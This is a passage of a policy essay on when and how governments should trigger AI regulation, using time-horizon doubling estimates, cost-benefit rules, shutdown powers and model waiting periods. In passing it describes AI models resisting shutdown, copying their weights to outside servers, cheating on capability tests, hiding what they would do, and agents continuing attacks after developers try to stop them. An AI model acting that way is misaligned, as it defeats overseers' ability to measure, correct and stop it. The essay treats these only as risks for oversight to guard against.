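| No law on the subject | Everything | 51 months to a duty, 63 to fines (EU, general-purpose models) |
| A law that legislators are eager to amend | Passage and entry into force | 8 months (the Omnibus) |
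| A law that lets officials change a threshold | Adoption, then a period for objections | 3 to 6 months after adoption (EU rule, not yet used for compute) |
| A power to issue orders to one company | The decision | 3 days from launch (Fable 5) |

The third row describes a delegated power. When the Commission adopts a change to the AI Act's compute threshold, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The change can take effect sooner if both say early that they will not object. A delegated power therefore removes most of the passage stage, but the Commission still has to prepare the change, which can take longer than the objection period.

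Legislators give up some control in exchange for this speed. They limit the loss by delegating only "non-essential elements" (the term used in the EU treaties), such as a number or a list, and by keeping the right to revoke the power. A government could use such a power to change a trigger value, but not to create a licensing system that was not in the original law.

Drafting standards in advance would have removed the main reason for the Omnibus delay. The equivalent standard for a time-horizon trigger is a published method that states which tasks count, how to score cheating and who may run the test. However, a standard written too early may describe outdated tests. Legislators could set the parts that change slowly, such as the scoring rules and report format, and have testers renew the tasks every few months. The companies with the most expertise will want to help write the standard,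 so the drafting committee also needs members whose employers do not have to comply with it.

Staging duties lets the easiest ones take effect early. A legislature might require incident reports within three months, testing within a year and independent audits a year after that. Before the testing duty starts, officials would learn from the reports which tests matter. But the expensive duties come last, which gives companies the most time to lobby against them. In Europe, legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems and left the early bans in place.

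Enforcement can start on the same day as the duty, as it did in California, where the attorney general could seek penalties from January 2026. This removes the extra year that Europe leaves between duty and enforcement, but the authority must hire its staff before the law applies, and a company may be punished for misreading a rule that nobody has yet interpreted. A careful company might therefore hold back harmless products.

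A legislature can reduce that risk by giving the authority power to demand information from the first day, with penalties for refusing to answer or answering falsely, and power to fine for other breaches six months later. The authority would then at least know whether a trigger point had been reached while people were still working out the details of the response.

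## Setting the threshold early enough

A trigger has to be set below the danger level by the amount the indicator will rise during the response. On the Thames that rise is between 11 and 28 cm, and engineers can subtract it from the danger level. If an indicator doubles at regular intervals, planners have to divide the danger level by the factor it will grow during the response.

Call the danger level D, the lead time L and the doubling time d. During the response the indicator doubles L/d times, so a reading of T at the start becomes T × 2^(L/d) by the end. The response is just in time if that equals D, which gives

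T = D / 2^(L/d)

The rule assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fits the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no slowdown that would suggest a ceiling.

### A two-year response to the month-long project

For the month-long project, D is 167 hours. Suppose the government needs 24 months to get independent testing and stronger security working: 1 month to measure the model, 2 to decide, 12 to write the rules and 9 for developers to comply. That estimate is optimistic for a government with no law in place, since the EU took more than twice as long to impose duties on general-purpose models.

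| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Trigger | A model above the trigger | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 15.5 hours | Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) | April 2026 |
| 4 months | 6 | 2.6 hours | GPT-5 (3.6 hours) | August 2025 |
| 89 days | 8.2 | 34 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour) | February 2025 |

The readings for the two older models come from METR's January 2026 table. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat.

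Officials following METR's chart in August 2025 would not have known that GPT-5 had passed the 2.6-hour trigger, because METR put the model at 2.3 hours at the time. The chart did not cross the trigger until November, when METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2.9 hours. METR raised GPT-5 to 3.6 hours only in January 2026, after changing its tasks. Measurement alone would have delayed the trigger by three months, and the plan allows one month for that stage.

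### Where the doubling times come from

All three doubling times come from METR. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of 7 months since 2019 and possibly 4 months in 2024. In January 2026, METR calculated 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. More recently, Faisal cites a report that METR's November update shows a doubling every 3.6 months.

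These figures mostly describe the same models over different periods, so a planner who picks one is guessing which period the next two years will resemble. The long series has more data, but its early models, such as GPT-2, have little in common with today's. The recent series is more relevant but includes few models. METR published no interval for the 89-day figure.

For the period since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. If the response takes 24 months, the trigger would be 1.5 hours at the shortest doubling time and 7.2 hours at the longest. The choice of tasks matters about as much as chance. METR's old task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for that period and its new one gave 131, which lowers the trigger from 7.8 hours to 3.5 even though the actual pace of AI improvement was the same.

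A shorter response makes these errors less important.

| Lead time | Trigger if d = 7 months | Trigger if d = 4 months | Trigger if d = 89 days | Highest trigger divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 34 minutes | 27 |
| 12 months | 51 hours | 21 hours | 9.7 hours | 5.2 |
| 3 months | 124 hours | 99 hours | 82 hours | 1.5 |

Because L is in the exponent, doubling the lead time squares the ratio in the last column. A government that can respond in three months therefore hardly needs to know the doubling time, but one that takes two years needs a far more precise estimate of it than anyone has.

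### If the doubling time shrinks

The formula also assumes that d stays the same throughout the response. This is doubtful because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index of general capability correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds, the doubling time halves when the index rises twice as fast. If the doubling time were 4 months in the first year and 2 months in the second, the horizon would double nine times in 24 months instead of six, and the trigger would be 20 minutes.

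Researchers disagree about what caused the speed-up, and the cause affects whether it will last. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, the speed-up should fade when companies can no longer raise spending so quickly. METR, which saw internal data, is confident that faster growth in compute is not the cause. If AI itself is speeding up the research, better models could shorten the doubling time further. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months but has little confidence in this conclusion.

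The speed-up may also be limited to some kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. A government can reasonably assume a short doubling time for software, but it has less reason to do so for laboratory biology.

Experts did not foresee the change at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A planner should therefore calculate the trigger twice, once using the current estimate of the doubling time and once using a much shorter one.

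### Jumps between models

New models move the indicator in steps, not along a smooth curve. One model may fall just short of the trigger and the next may land well above it, so that part of the lead time has gone before anybody can act. If the indicator can rise by a factor of J between two readings, the trigger has to be lower by the same factor:

T = D / (J × 2^(L/d))

In METR's January table, the leading horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 for OpenAI's o3, which came out less than two months later. It then rose to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. These increases are by factors of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, so 2 is a reasonable value for J. Using 2 lowers the four-month trigger from 2.6 hours to 1.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below 1.3 hours and o3 is above it on both METR's old tasks and its new ones, so this trigger would have fired in April 2025.

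J has to be larger if testers skip models. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in the summer of 2026 the chart still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. If METR had skipped o3, the horizon would have jumped by a factor of 3.6 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, and the trigger would have had to be set at 44 minutes.

A change in scoring can also look like a jump. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either below Mythos Preview's 16 hours or more than four times that, depending on how METR (2026) scored cheating. A planner can estimate J from past readings only if testers scored them all the same way.

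### With the response already enacted

Suppose that the legislature has already passed the law, the agency has written the rules and developers are ready to comply. The only remaining steps are measurement and decision, which take 3 months. At a four-month doubling time, the indicator grows by a factor of 1.7 in that period, and the trigger rises from 2.6 hours to about 99 hours.

METR's January suite cannot read 99 hours reliably. The longer tasks that METR added in November may help, although Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If testers have no better test, the government can put the trigger at the old suite's ceiling of 16 hours. The time left from any reading R is

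d × log2(D / R)

which is 13.5 months for a reading of 16 hours and a doubling time of 4 months. It is about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and almost 24 if it doubles every 7 months. A three-month response would be in time at all three rates. At the middle rate, however, the government would act ten months earlier than it needed to, because the test cannot measure anything closer to the danger.

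Under this plan, developers do the nine months of compliance work before the trigger fires, and some of that work will be wasted if models never reach the danger level. If developers wait for the decision before starting, the lead time is 12 months and the trigger is 21 hours. A legislature that enacts a response in advance therefore has to say how much developers must prepare before the trigger fires, and it could ask for the slow parts, such as secure data centres, first.

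### The buffers companies have used

Anthropic built this kind of margin into its first policy, in September 2023. The company would retest its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed to set its test thresholds a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous ability. The interval between tests corresponds to J. A model could fall just short of a threshold in one round and grow fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for the response.

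That may not have been much time. If training compute grew fourfold a year and better methods made it three times as productive each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. A factor of 1.5 would then last two months, and the full sixfold buffer would last almost nine.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned early-warning tests to flag a model some way before it reached a critical level of ability. It aimed to repeat them for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

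Both companies later dropped their fixed numbers. Anthropic replaced its own with the case-by-case argument described earlier. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision kept the early-warning tests and gave them an "alert threshold", set so that a model should not reach the critical level before the next round of tests, but it committed the company only to regular testing. A written argument can take account of evidence that a fixed factor ignores, such as a surprising result in a related test. But outsiders cannot work out how many months of warning it provides. With the fixed numbers, anyone could have done the sum above and objected that two months was too short.

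### What acting early costs

A lower trigger gives more time and also makes it more likely that the government will spend money on a danger that never comes. A simple rule weighs the two. Let p be the probability that the indicator reaches the danger level within the lead time, A the avoidable loss (the harm that acting now would prevent) and C the cost of acting. The government should act when

p × A > C

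Suppose, using invented figures, that the tests and security measures cost $2 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm. Acting is then worthwhile once p exceeds 10%.

Officials can estimate p from the doubling times. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the horizon will double every 89 days, a 50% chance that it will double every 4 months and a 30% chance every 7 months. If the response takes 24 months, p depends on the latest reading.

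| Latest reading | Doubling times at which models reach 167 hours within 24 months | p | p × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 minutes | None | 0% | $0 |
| 34 minutes to 2.6 hours | 89 days | 20% | $4 billion |
| 2.6 to 15.5 hours | 89 days, 4 months | 70% | $14 billion |
| Over 15.5 hours | All three | 100% | $20 billion |

If the response costs $2 billion, the trigger is 34 minutes, even though officials think the doubling time behind that figure is the least likely of the three. At $8 billion the trigger is 2.6 hours, and at $15 billion it is 15.5 hours. Officials can therefore set a trigger without agreeing on one doubling time, as long as they give each one a weight and estimate the cost of the response. In practice p would rise smoothly, since many other doubling times are possible.

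A can be much smaller than the total harm, because some harm will happen despite the response and some could still be prevented if the government waited for the next reading. Suppose that each month of delay causes $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. With p at 20%, waiting three months would cause an expected 0.2 × $3 billion, or $600 million, of harm. If the next reading were certain to show whether the response was needed, waiting would also save an expected 0.8 × $2 billion, or $1.6 billion, in unnecessary spending, so it would be the better choice. With p at 70%, waiting would cause an expected $2.1 billion of harm and save $600 million, so the government should act at once. The case for waiting is weaker when the next reading will reveal less, and a new reading of time horizons reveals very little.

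### When nobody agrees on the probability

Under deep uncertainty, the parties may not agree on a value for p. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

Suppose one group puts p at 0.2% and another at 20%. They will disagree about the $2 billion response, which is worthwhile only above 10%. But a $20 million step that prevented the same harm would be worthwhile above 0.1%, so both groups should support it. Officials can calculate this break-even probability, C/A, without any forecast. The disagreement about p matters only for responses whose break-even probability falls between the competing estimates. Cheap steps usually prevent less harm than expensive ones, so each needs its own value of A.

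Another method is to compare the worst mistake each choice could lead to. Acting without need wastes $2 billion, while failing to act when needed loses $18 billion more than acting would have. A government that wants to limit its worst mistake will therefore act. But this method doesn't take probability into account, so it gives the same answer for a danger with a one-in-a-million chance, and somebody still has to decide which dangers are plausible enough to count.

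Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, analyse a harder version of the problem. A developer learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while working on it, and wants to take it further than the regulator would like. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn.

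The answer is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on how far development may go, with no extra charge for progress below the limit. Below the limit, the developer is free to respond to what it learns. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, a more cautious regulator with the same information would also want it to stop. The limit is there for cases where the developer is just hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, knowing the same things, would not be. A tax that rises steadily with development doesn't protect against this. When the possible harm is rare and extreme, each month without a disaster makes the developer a little more optimistic, and in the worst case the regulator's losses are unlimited.

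If the regulator also learns, the best limit changes only with the regulator's own beliefs. This suggests that officials should raise a trigger's threshold when their own tests show that a model is safer than they feared, not because a developer has become more confident.

The model gives stronger support for having a hard threshold than for setting it at any particular value. It assumes the regulator and developer start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, so they don't have to agree on how the evidence will develop, but they still need a starting estimate. It also assumes a single developer. If there are several, a limit that binds only one country's companies may let others go ahead, and the guarantee no longer holds.

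### Waiting for a clearer reading

Officials can reduce false alarms by collecting more readings before they act, but the indicator keeps growing in the meantime. Raso and colleagues describe this trade-off for averages of river flow. An average over a longer period is more precise because it uses more data, but it reacts more slowly and is biased when conditions are changing.

Suppose testers measure the frontier every three months, each reading has a random error of one doubling, and the true horizon doubles every four months. Averaging the last four readings cuts the random error to half a doubling. But those readings are on average 4.5 months old, so the average is 1.1 doublings too low, which is more than the half doubling of error that averaging removes.

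Officials could fit a rising line through the four readings instead. That removes the lag, but the estimate at the end of the line has an error of 0.84 doublings, only slightly smaller than that of a single reading. Errors that the readings share, such as a wrong guess of how long a task takes people, do not average out. Improving the tests is a more promising way to reduce false alarms than waiting for more readings from the existing ones.

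A simpler safeguard is to require two readings in a row above the trigger. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. The second reading adds three months to the lead time, so the trigger for the 24-month response has to fall from 2.6 hours to 1.6. More harmless models will pass the lower trigger, which offsets some of the reduction in false alarms. If the government cannot find a trigger value that keeps both false and missed alarms acceptably low, it needs another signpost or a fixed policy that does not depend on one.

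Evidence about the doubling time arrives even more slowly. Over a year, the horizon doubles 3 times at the four-month rate and 1.7 times at the seven-month rate, a difference of 1.3 doublings. If each reading has an error of one doubling, the difference between two readings has an error of 1.4, so a year's wait would not separate the two rates. The gap would take 26 months to reach twice the error, which is longer than the response takes. If better tests halved the error, it would still take 13 months. Readings of more models would help, but officials who delay a decision by one quarter to see which trend is right will usually learn little.

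### When the trigger lies in the past

By May 2026, METR had published readings above all three triggers for a 24-month response. Faisal's figure implies that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long when OpenAI began to release it in September 2026. If that is right, models would reach 167 hours in about March 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, May 2027 with one of four months, and November 2027 with one of seven months. A 24-month response that began in December 2026 would be ready in December 2028, 13 to 21 months late.

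A government in this position can start late or decide that the trigger was wrong. Ziosi and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, and those who delay may leave society exposed to serious harm.

People who would wait can argue that the trigger was on the wrong scale. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI agents can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If the danger begins at 167 hours of real work and the gap is 33-fold at every success rate, the danger level on METR's scale is about 5,500 hours. The four-month trigger then rises from 2.6 hours to 86, a level no published reading has clearly passed. Naam also finds that the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between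 June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the doubling time would be longer and the trigger higher still.

Those who favor waiting can add that premature rules are hard to undo. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, the likely result was that 95% of the compliance effort went to requirements of little importance, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. A company can revise its policy in a few weeks, but a legislature may need years to change a law. Governments can also gather evidence while they wait. Ziosi and colleagues present California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules, and Amodei gives the same reason for Anthropic's support of transparency laws in 2025.

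Amodei now argues for acting because, in his view, models such as Mythos Preview have made the risks plain. He worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Amodei has a stake in the outcome, since he runs a company that the rules would bind and that could afford them more easily than a small competitor. But the case for acting does not depend on his motives. The clearest evidence would be the harm itself, and other evidence that could settle the dispute may take longer to collect than the time that remains. Anthropic has also kept some of the best evidence confidential.

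A late response can still be worthwhile. If the danger persists after models reach 167 hours, each month sooner that the government puts its protections in place prevents a month of exposure. Missing a trigger reduces the avoidable loss in the cost rule, but not to zero, so officials should redo the calculation rather than assume it is too late to act.

As discussed earlier, Naam's objection is weaker for misuse than for automated research. His data on OpenAI's recent growth also cover only a few months at one company. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for detailed rules on automated research than for tighter security for model weights, which would protect against several dangers even if the forecast was wrong.

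A government can also set a later trigger if it can respond faster. Assuming a four-month doubling time, the frontier passed the trigger for a 24-month lead time in August 2025. With a lead time of 3 months, the trigger is 99 hours, which the frontier would reach in about February 2027.

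## Deciding in advance what happens when a trigger fires

A government can respond within three months only if it has decided most of the response before the trigger fires. When the US Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, it had not published what evidence would justify such an order, how Anthropic could contest it or what would end it. The table sets out these points for the month-long project, using invented details and the 21-hour trigger calculated earlier for a 12-month response.

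| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Within nine months, developers must protect their models' weights to a published standard and let licensed outsiders test each new model |
| Who decides | The head of the AI regulator, or a named deputy |
| Evidence | An approved tester's best estimate of any model's 50% time horizon is at least 21 hours, under published rules on cheating |
| Time allowed | One month to measure and two to decide, after which the duty starts by default |
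| Appeal | A developer can go to court but must prepare in the meantime |
| Lifting | The regulator ends the duty if later evidence shows that models above 167 hours are safe without it |

A time limit is easy to forget, but without one, an official who dislikes the duty can keep asking for another test and never have to refuse it.

### From extra reports to a shutdown

Responses differ in how much harm they do when the alarm was false, so the stronger ones need better evidence.

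| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent reports | One early indicator above its trigger | Staff time |
| Required outside testing | A capability reading above its trigger | Fees, and some weeks of delay |
| Limits on a model's use in AI research | Signs that research is outrunning people's ability to check it | Slower research, including useful research |
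| Hold on release | A dangerous ability without adequate safeguards | Lost sales, and customers who have to wait |
| Shutdown | Strong evidence that serious harm is near | Customers lose a service they already depend on |

A government may have to prepare these responses in a different order. Suppose officials can issue a shutdown order in three days. At a four-month doubling time, the trigger for the order could be 164 hours, just below the danger level of 167. But if developers need a year to build and test the means of stopping their systems, the trigger for that work is 21 hours. A legislature should therefore separate the power to order a shutdown from the duty to be ready for one, because preparation has to start much earlier, even if officials never use the power.

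California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, includes such a duty. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Emirati news report, developers would prepare plans with their cloud providers to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent bodies would test the plans regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

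The California report acknowledges that a model is hard to stop once it is running on servers its developer does not control. For an open model, the last reliable response is therefore to hold the release, because anyone may have a copy after release.

### Automatic triggers and official discretion

Legislators can have a measure take effect automatically when an indicator reaches its trigger, or leave the decision to an official. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues for the automatic approach in *Adaptive AI Laws*. He wants politicians to pass laws now that stay dormant until AI has a particular effect or reaches a particular level of ability. Such a law might raise unemployment benefits if job losses mounted, or cut corporate subsidies if employment grew. Other rules could gradually become stricter as models became more powerful.

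Skladany expects three benefits. The law would take effect before a problem became too large to control, legislators would have to think through several futures instead of waiting to see which one arrived, and developers would know beforehand what legal consequences each advance would bring. He answers the charge of rigidity by saying that legislators could always amend the law. But an amendment takes months or years, and a badly chosen trigger would stay in force in the meantime.

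His proposal also leaves open the hardest choice, which is what benchmark should trigger the law. One of his examples would ban developers from training models on data about human psychological weaknesses once AI reached "a predetermined AI benchmark", but he doesn't name the benchmark. A law that takes effect automatically needs an indicator that can be read only one way. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that such a law would also have to specify how to score cheating.

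Kolt and colleagues defend open-ended standards, which give officials discretion, on the grounds that nobody can foresee which facts will matter. Officials with discretion can ignore a reading they know is wrong, and they can act when no indicator has moved, for example on a danger that nobody thought to measure.

But Kolt and colleagues also argue, in a point that counts against discretion, that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time. A border closure, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. An official who is free to wait for better information will be tempted to do so during that period, because developers will be lobbying for delay and nobody can blame the official for a disaster that hasn't happened.

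Removing the decision would help only modestly if the other links stayed as weak as before. If each of the six links described at the start holds nine times in ten, the whole chain holds 53% of the time, and without the decision it holds 59% of the time. The gain is larger if the decision is the weakest link. If the decision holds only half the time and the other links still hold nine times in ten, removing it raises the chance that the whole chain holds from 30% to 59%.

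A default can combine automatic action with an official's judgment. The measure starts on a fixed date after the reading unless the responsible official publishes reasons to stop it. This works well for extra reporting and testing, which do little harm if the alarm was false. But an official should have to decide whether to order a shutdown, because otherwise one faulty test could cut off millions of users.

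### A clear threshold and a judge

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, worries more about officials acting for the wrong reasons than about officials failing to act. The government could use a power to shut down dangerous models to punish a company the president dislikes, or to suppress a model whose answers offend it. Cato therefore wants a law to name one responsible agency, define as objectively as possible the catastrophe that justifies action, and make the government prove its case to a judge before any shutdown.

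Cato cites Anthropic's draft bill as a model for the threshold. The bill defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. This definition specifies how much harm counts, but not when a government may act to prevent it. If officials must wait for the harm, they will act too late. If they may act on a forecast, they need to know how likely the harm must be, which brings back the vagueness that Cato wants to remove. For example, if officials estimate a 5% chance that an AI model will help somebody kill 1,000 people, the possible harm is well over the threshold, but the definition doesn't determine whether 5% is enough to justify acting.

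Legislators could add a probability and a period, such as a 10% chance within 30 days, although experts would probably disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold. A list of observable events would be easier to apply. It might include a model copying its own weights to an outside server, or agents continuing an attack after their developer has tried to stop them.

California differs from Cato on when a judge gets involved. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that under the state's proposal an order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it and ask a court to suspend it.

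Whether officials should act before or after a judge reviews the decision depends partly on how likely they are to be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shutdown costs $100 million a day, a real danger does $1 billion of harm a day, and a judge takes three days and always rules correctly. Waiting for the judge costs $3 billion if the danger is real, and acting first costs $300 million if it is not. Acting first is therefore better if officials are right more than one time in eleven.

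A faster court reduces the amount at stake but doesn't change that ratio. If a judge on call could rule within six hours, waiting would cost at most $250 million, which a country might accept for protection against abuse. Cato notes that American law already provides expedited review when a risk is imminent. But some harms take less than six hours, and a later order can't reach a model that has copied itself to outside servers. A legislature could let officials act first only in such cases, with the order lapsing after a day or two unless a judge confirms it.

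### What would set off the current proposals

The table covers the main emergency powers and limits on AI research under discussion in November 2026. The California entries come from UA.News, Al Bayan and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The third row comes from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the fourth from Broadband Breakfast and Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The last row relies on a partisan site's account of Amodei's essay, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

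| Proposal | Action | Who decides | What would start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: shutdown | Stop a model, or take a milder measure if that is enough | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| California: research cap | Limit the use of AI to design AI | The state | A risk of catastrophic harm |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Stop a dangerous model | The federal government | "A serious and immediate danger" |
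| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Slow or shut down a system | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A reported incident, or a system that officials consider capable of "catastrophic harm" |
| Amodei's waiting period | Keep a new model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days | Nobody; a qualified agency could extend it | The end of the model's training |

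A model's time horizon, however long, would not by itself trigger California's shutdown power or the SAFE AI Act's, because a test result does not show that harm is near. Using either power would require something like logs of agents attacking a hospital network, or evidence that model weights were moving to an unknown server. Because these powers are for the last stage of a danger, a government with no others could not respond while models were approaching the danger level. This is why California's report also proposes compulsory testing throughout a model's development.

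California adds a condition that could delay an order. Al Bayan reports that the developer has to contain the danger first, and that the state steps in only if the company can't or won't. CalMatters describes the power as applying when companies refuse to act, which might not cover a developer that tries hard and fails. The public would still be in danger in that case, so the eventual law should cover failure as well as refusal, and specify how many hours the developer has.

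The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process" and "targeted" authority. They were still asking for comments on the text when they announced the outline, and their announcement doesn't explain what evidence would prove that a danger is serious or immediate. The governor's announcement gives no threshold at which California would cap AI research. The state would at least have a possible indicator, because the same report would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate their research.

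Accounts differ on whether the Kill Switch bill would require an incident before officials could act. Broadband Breakfast describes the order as following a report of an incident, while Law360 describes a power over systems that officials deem capable of catastrophic harm. If Law360's description is right, a test result could be enough. The Department of Homeland Security would define a covered incident by rule, so Congress would be leaving part of the trigger to the department that acts on it.

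The bill would fine developers up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer earning $500 million a year from a system, the minimum for the bill to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day and would have to obey. One earning $30 billion a year takes in $82 million a day, so paying the fine would be cheaper than switching the system off. A penalty set as a share of revenue, like the EU's, would deter both.

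### The waiting period

All the triggers described so far are meant to start a response early enough, without changing the pace of AI. A waiting period is meant to slow that pace by lengthening the indicator's doubling time. If the indicator does grow more slowly, there is more time for every other response.

The wait slows research only to the extent that each new model speeds it up more than the last one did. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, its newest model makes research twice as fast as people could alone, and the one before it made research 1.8 times as fast. If the company has to use the older model for the first 60 days of each cycle, its average speed falls from 2 to 1.9. A doubling time of 4 months becomes 4.2, and the trigger for a 24-month response to the month-long project rises from 2.6 hours to 3.2. If the older model had made research only 1.4 times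 as fast, the doubling time would be 4.7 months and the trigger 4.9 hours. The wait therefore gains the most time when each model is much better than the last, which is also when people most need time to study the new one.

That example ignores compounding, since each delayed AI model also delays those it would have helped to build. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, apply the rule to a forecasting model that includes this effect, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from a single model of how AI progress might accelerate, and nobody has been able to test such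 a model against the event it predicts.

Even if the estimate is right, a 126-day delay would provide only a small part of the time a late government needs. The 24-month response that begins in December 2026 would arrive 13 to 21 months after models reached the danger level. The delay is less than a third of the smallest gap, and some of it would come only after models had passed 167 hours. Gould and Bostock compare the delay with Amodei's own hope that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" and find that his proposal falls well short.

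A wait also gives evaluators time for testing. METR needs one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, which just fits within Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait. METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research took at least 66 days, so a 60-day wait would end before evaluators had finished work of that kind. An agency with the power to extend the wait could base its length on the test results, so that the wait would start automatically but end at an official's discretion.

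Anthropic's version exempts safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software developer, objects that the company itself draws the line between safety and capabilities research. A better method of training honest models, for example, might also make them more useful. The rule also covers only models that advance the frontier, so an AI developer could avoid it by splitting one large improvement into several small updates. Regulators could reduce both problems by requiring a log of every research job that a new model runs during the wait and having an outside evaluator check a random sample.

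### Too much power, or too little

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but says nothing about the officials who would control the off switch. Le Pogam also expects large companies to shape rules that only they can afford to follow.

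Rejecting a new law would not remove the danger of abuse, because officials can already use export controls to cut off a model, as the Fable 5 order showed. A statute that named an agency, stated a standard of evidence and required a quick hearing could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now, provided that it also stopped them from using export controls for the same purpose. Le Pogam's second complaint is harder to address through drafting, because the largest developers will still have the most influence on the rules even if a compute or revenue threshold spares small companies.

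Critics on the other side think the same proposals permit too much. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who says that nothing in Amodei's essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the ideas but doubts the company behind them. He says the one federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the draft would in effect have left the Commerce Department as the only agency able to block a model.

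Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's dangers, so official approval could make dangerous work look respectable. This is a serious objection to capability triggers, because a low score can mean that the test missed a capability. It is weaker against a waiting period, which starts regardless of test results. The objection is also stronger for loss of control, where a model may hide what it would do, than for a skill such as hacking, which testers can observe directly.

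How strong the measures should be depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) replies that this would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

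America's lead over China limits smaller measures too. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 126-day delay that applied only to American companies would use up about a third to two thirds of that lead.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, supports slowing down now to gain lead time for preparation. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, thinks companies and governments do not yet have the security and risk management they would need to slow down sharply later. If he is right, a shutdown power is of little use until somebody has put these in place. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast as they can. That figure is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but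 the argument about preparation would still hold if it were much lower.

### When to lift a measure

When a tested capability triggers a hold on a model's release, officials should state in the order what will end the hold, so that the developer knows what to work on. Emergency measures often end when the reading falls back below the trigger, but a model's time horizon won't shrink during the hold, so a different condition is needed. The hold could end, for example, when safeguards withstand outside attack or when defences make the ability less dangerous.

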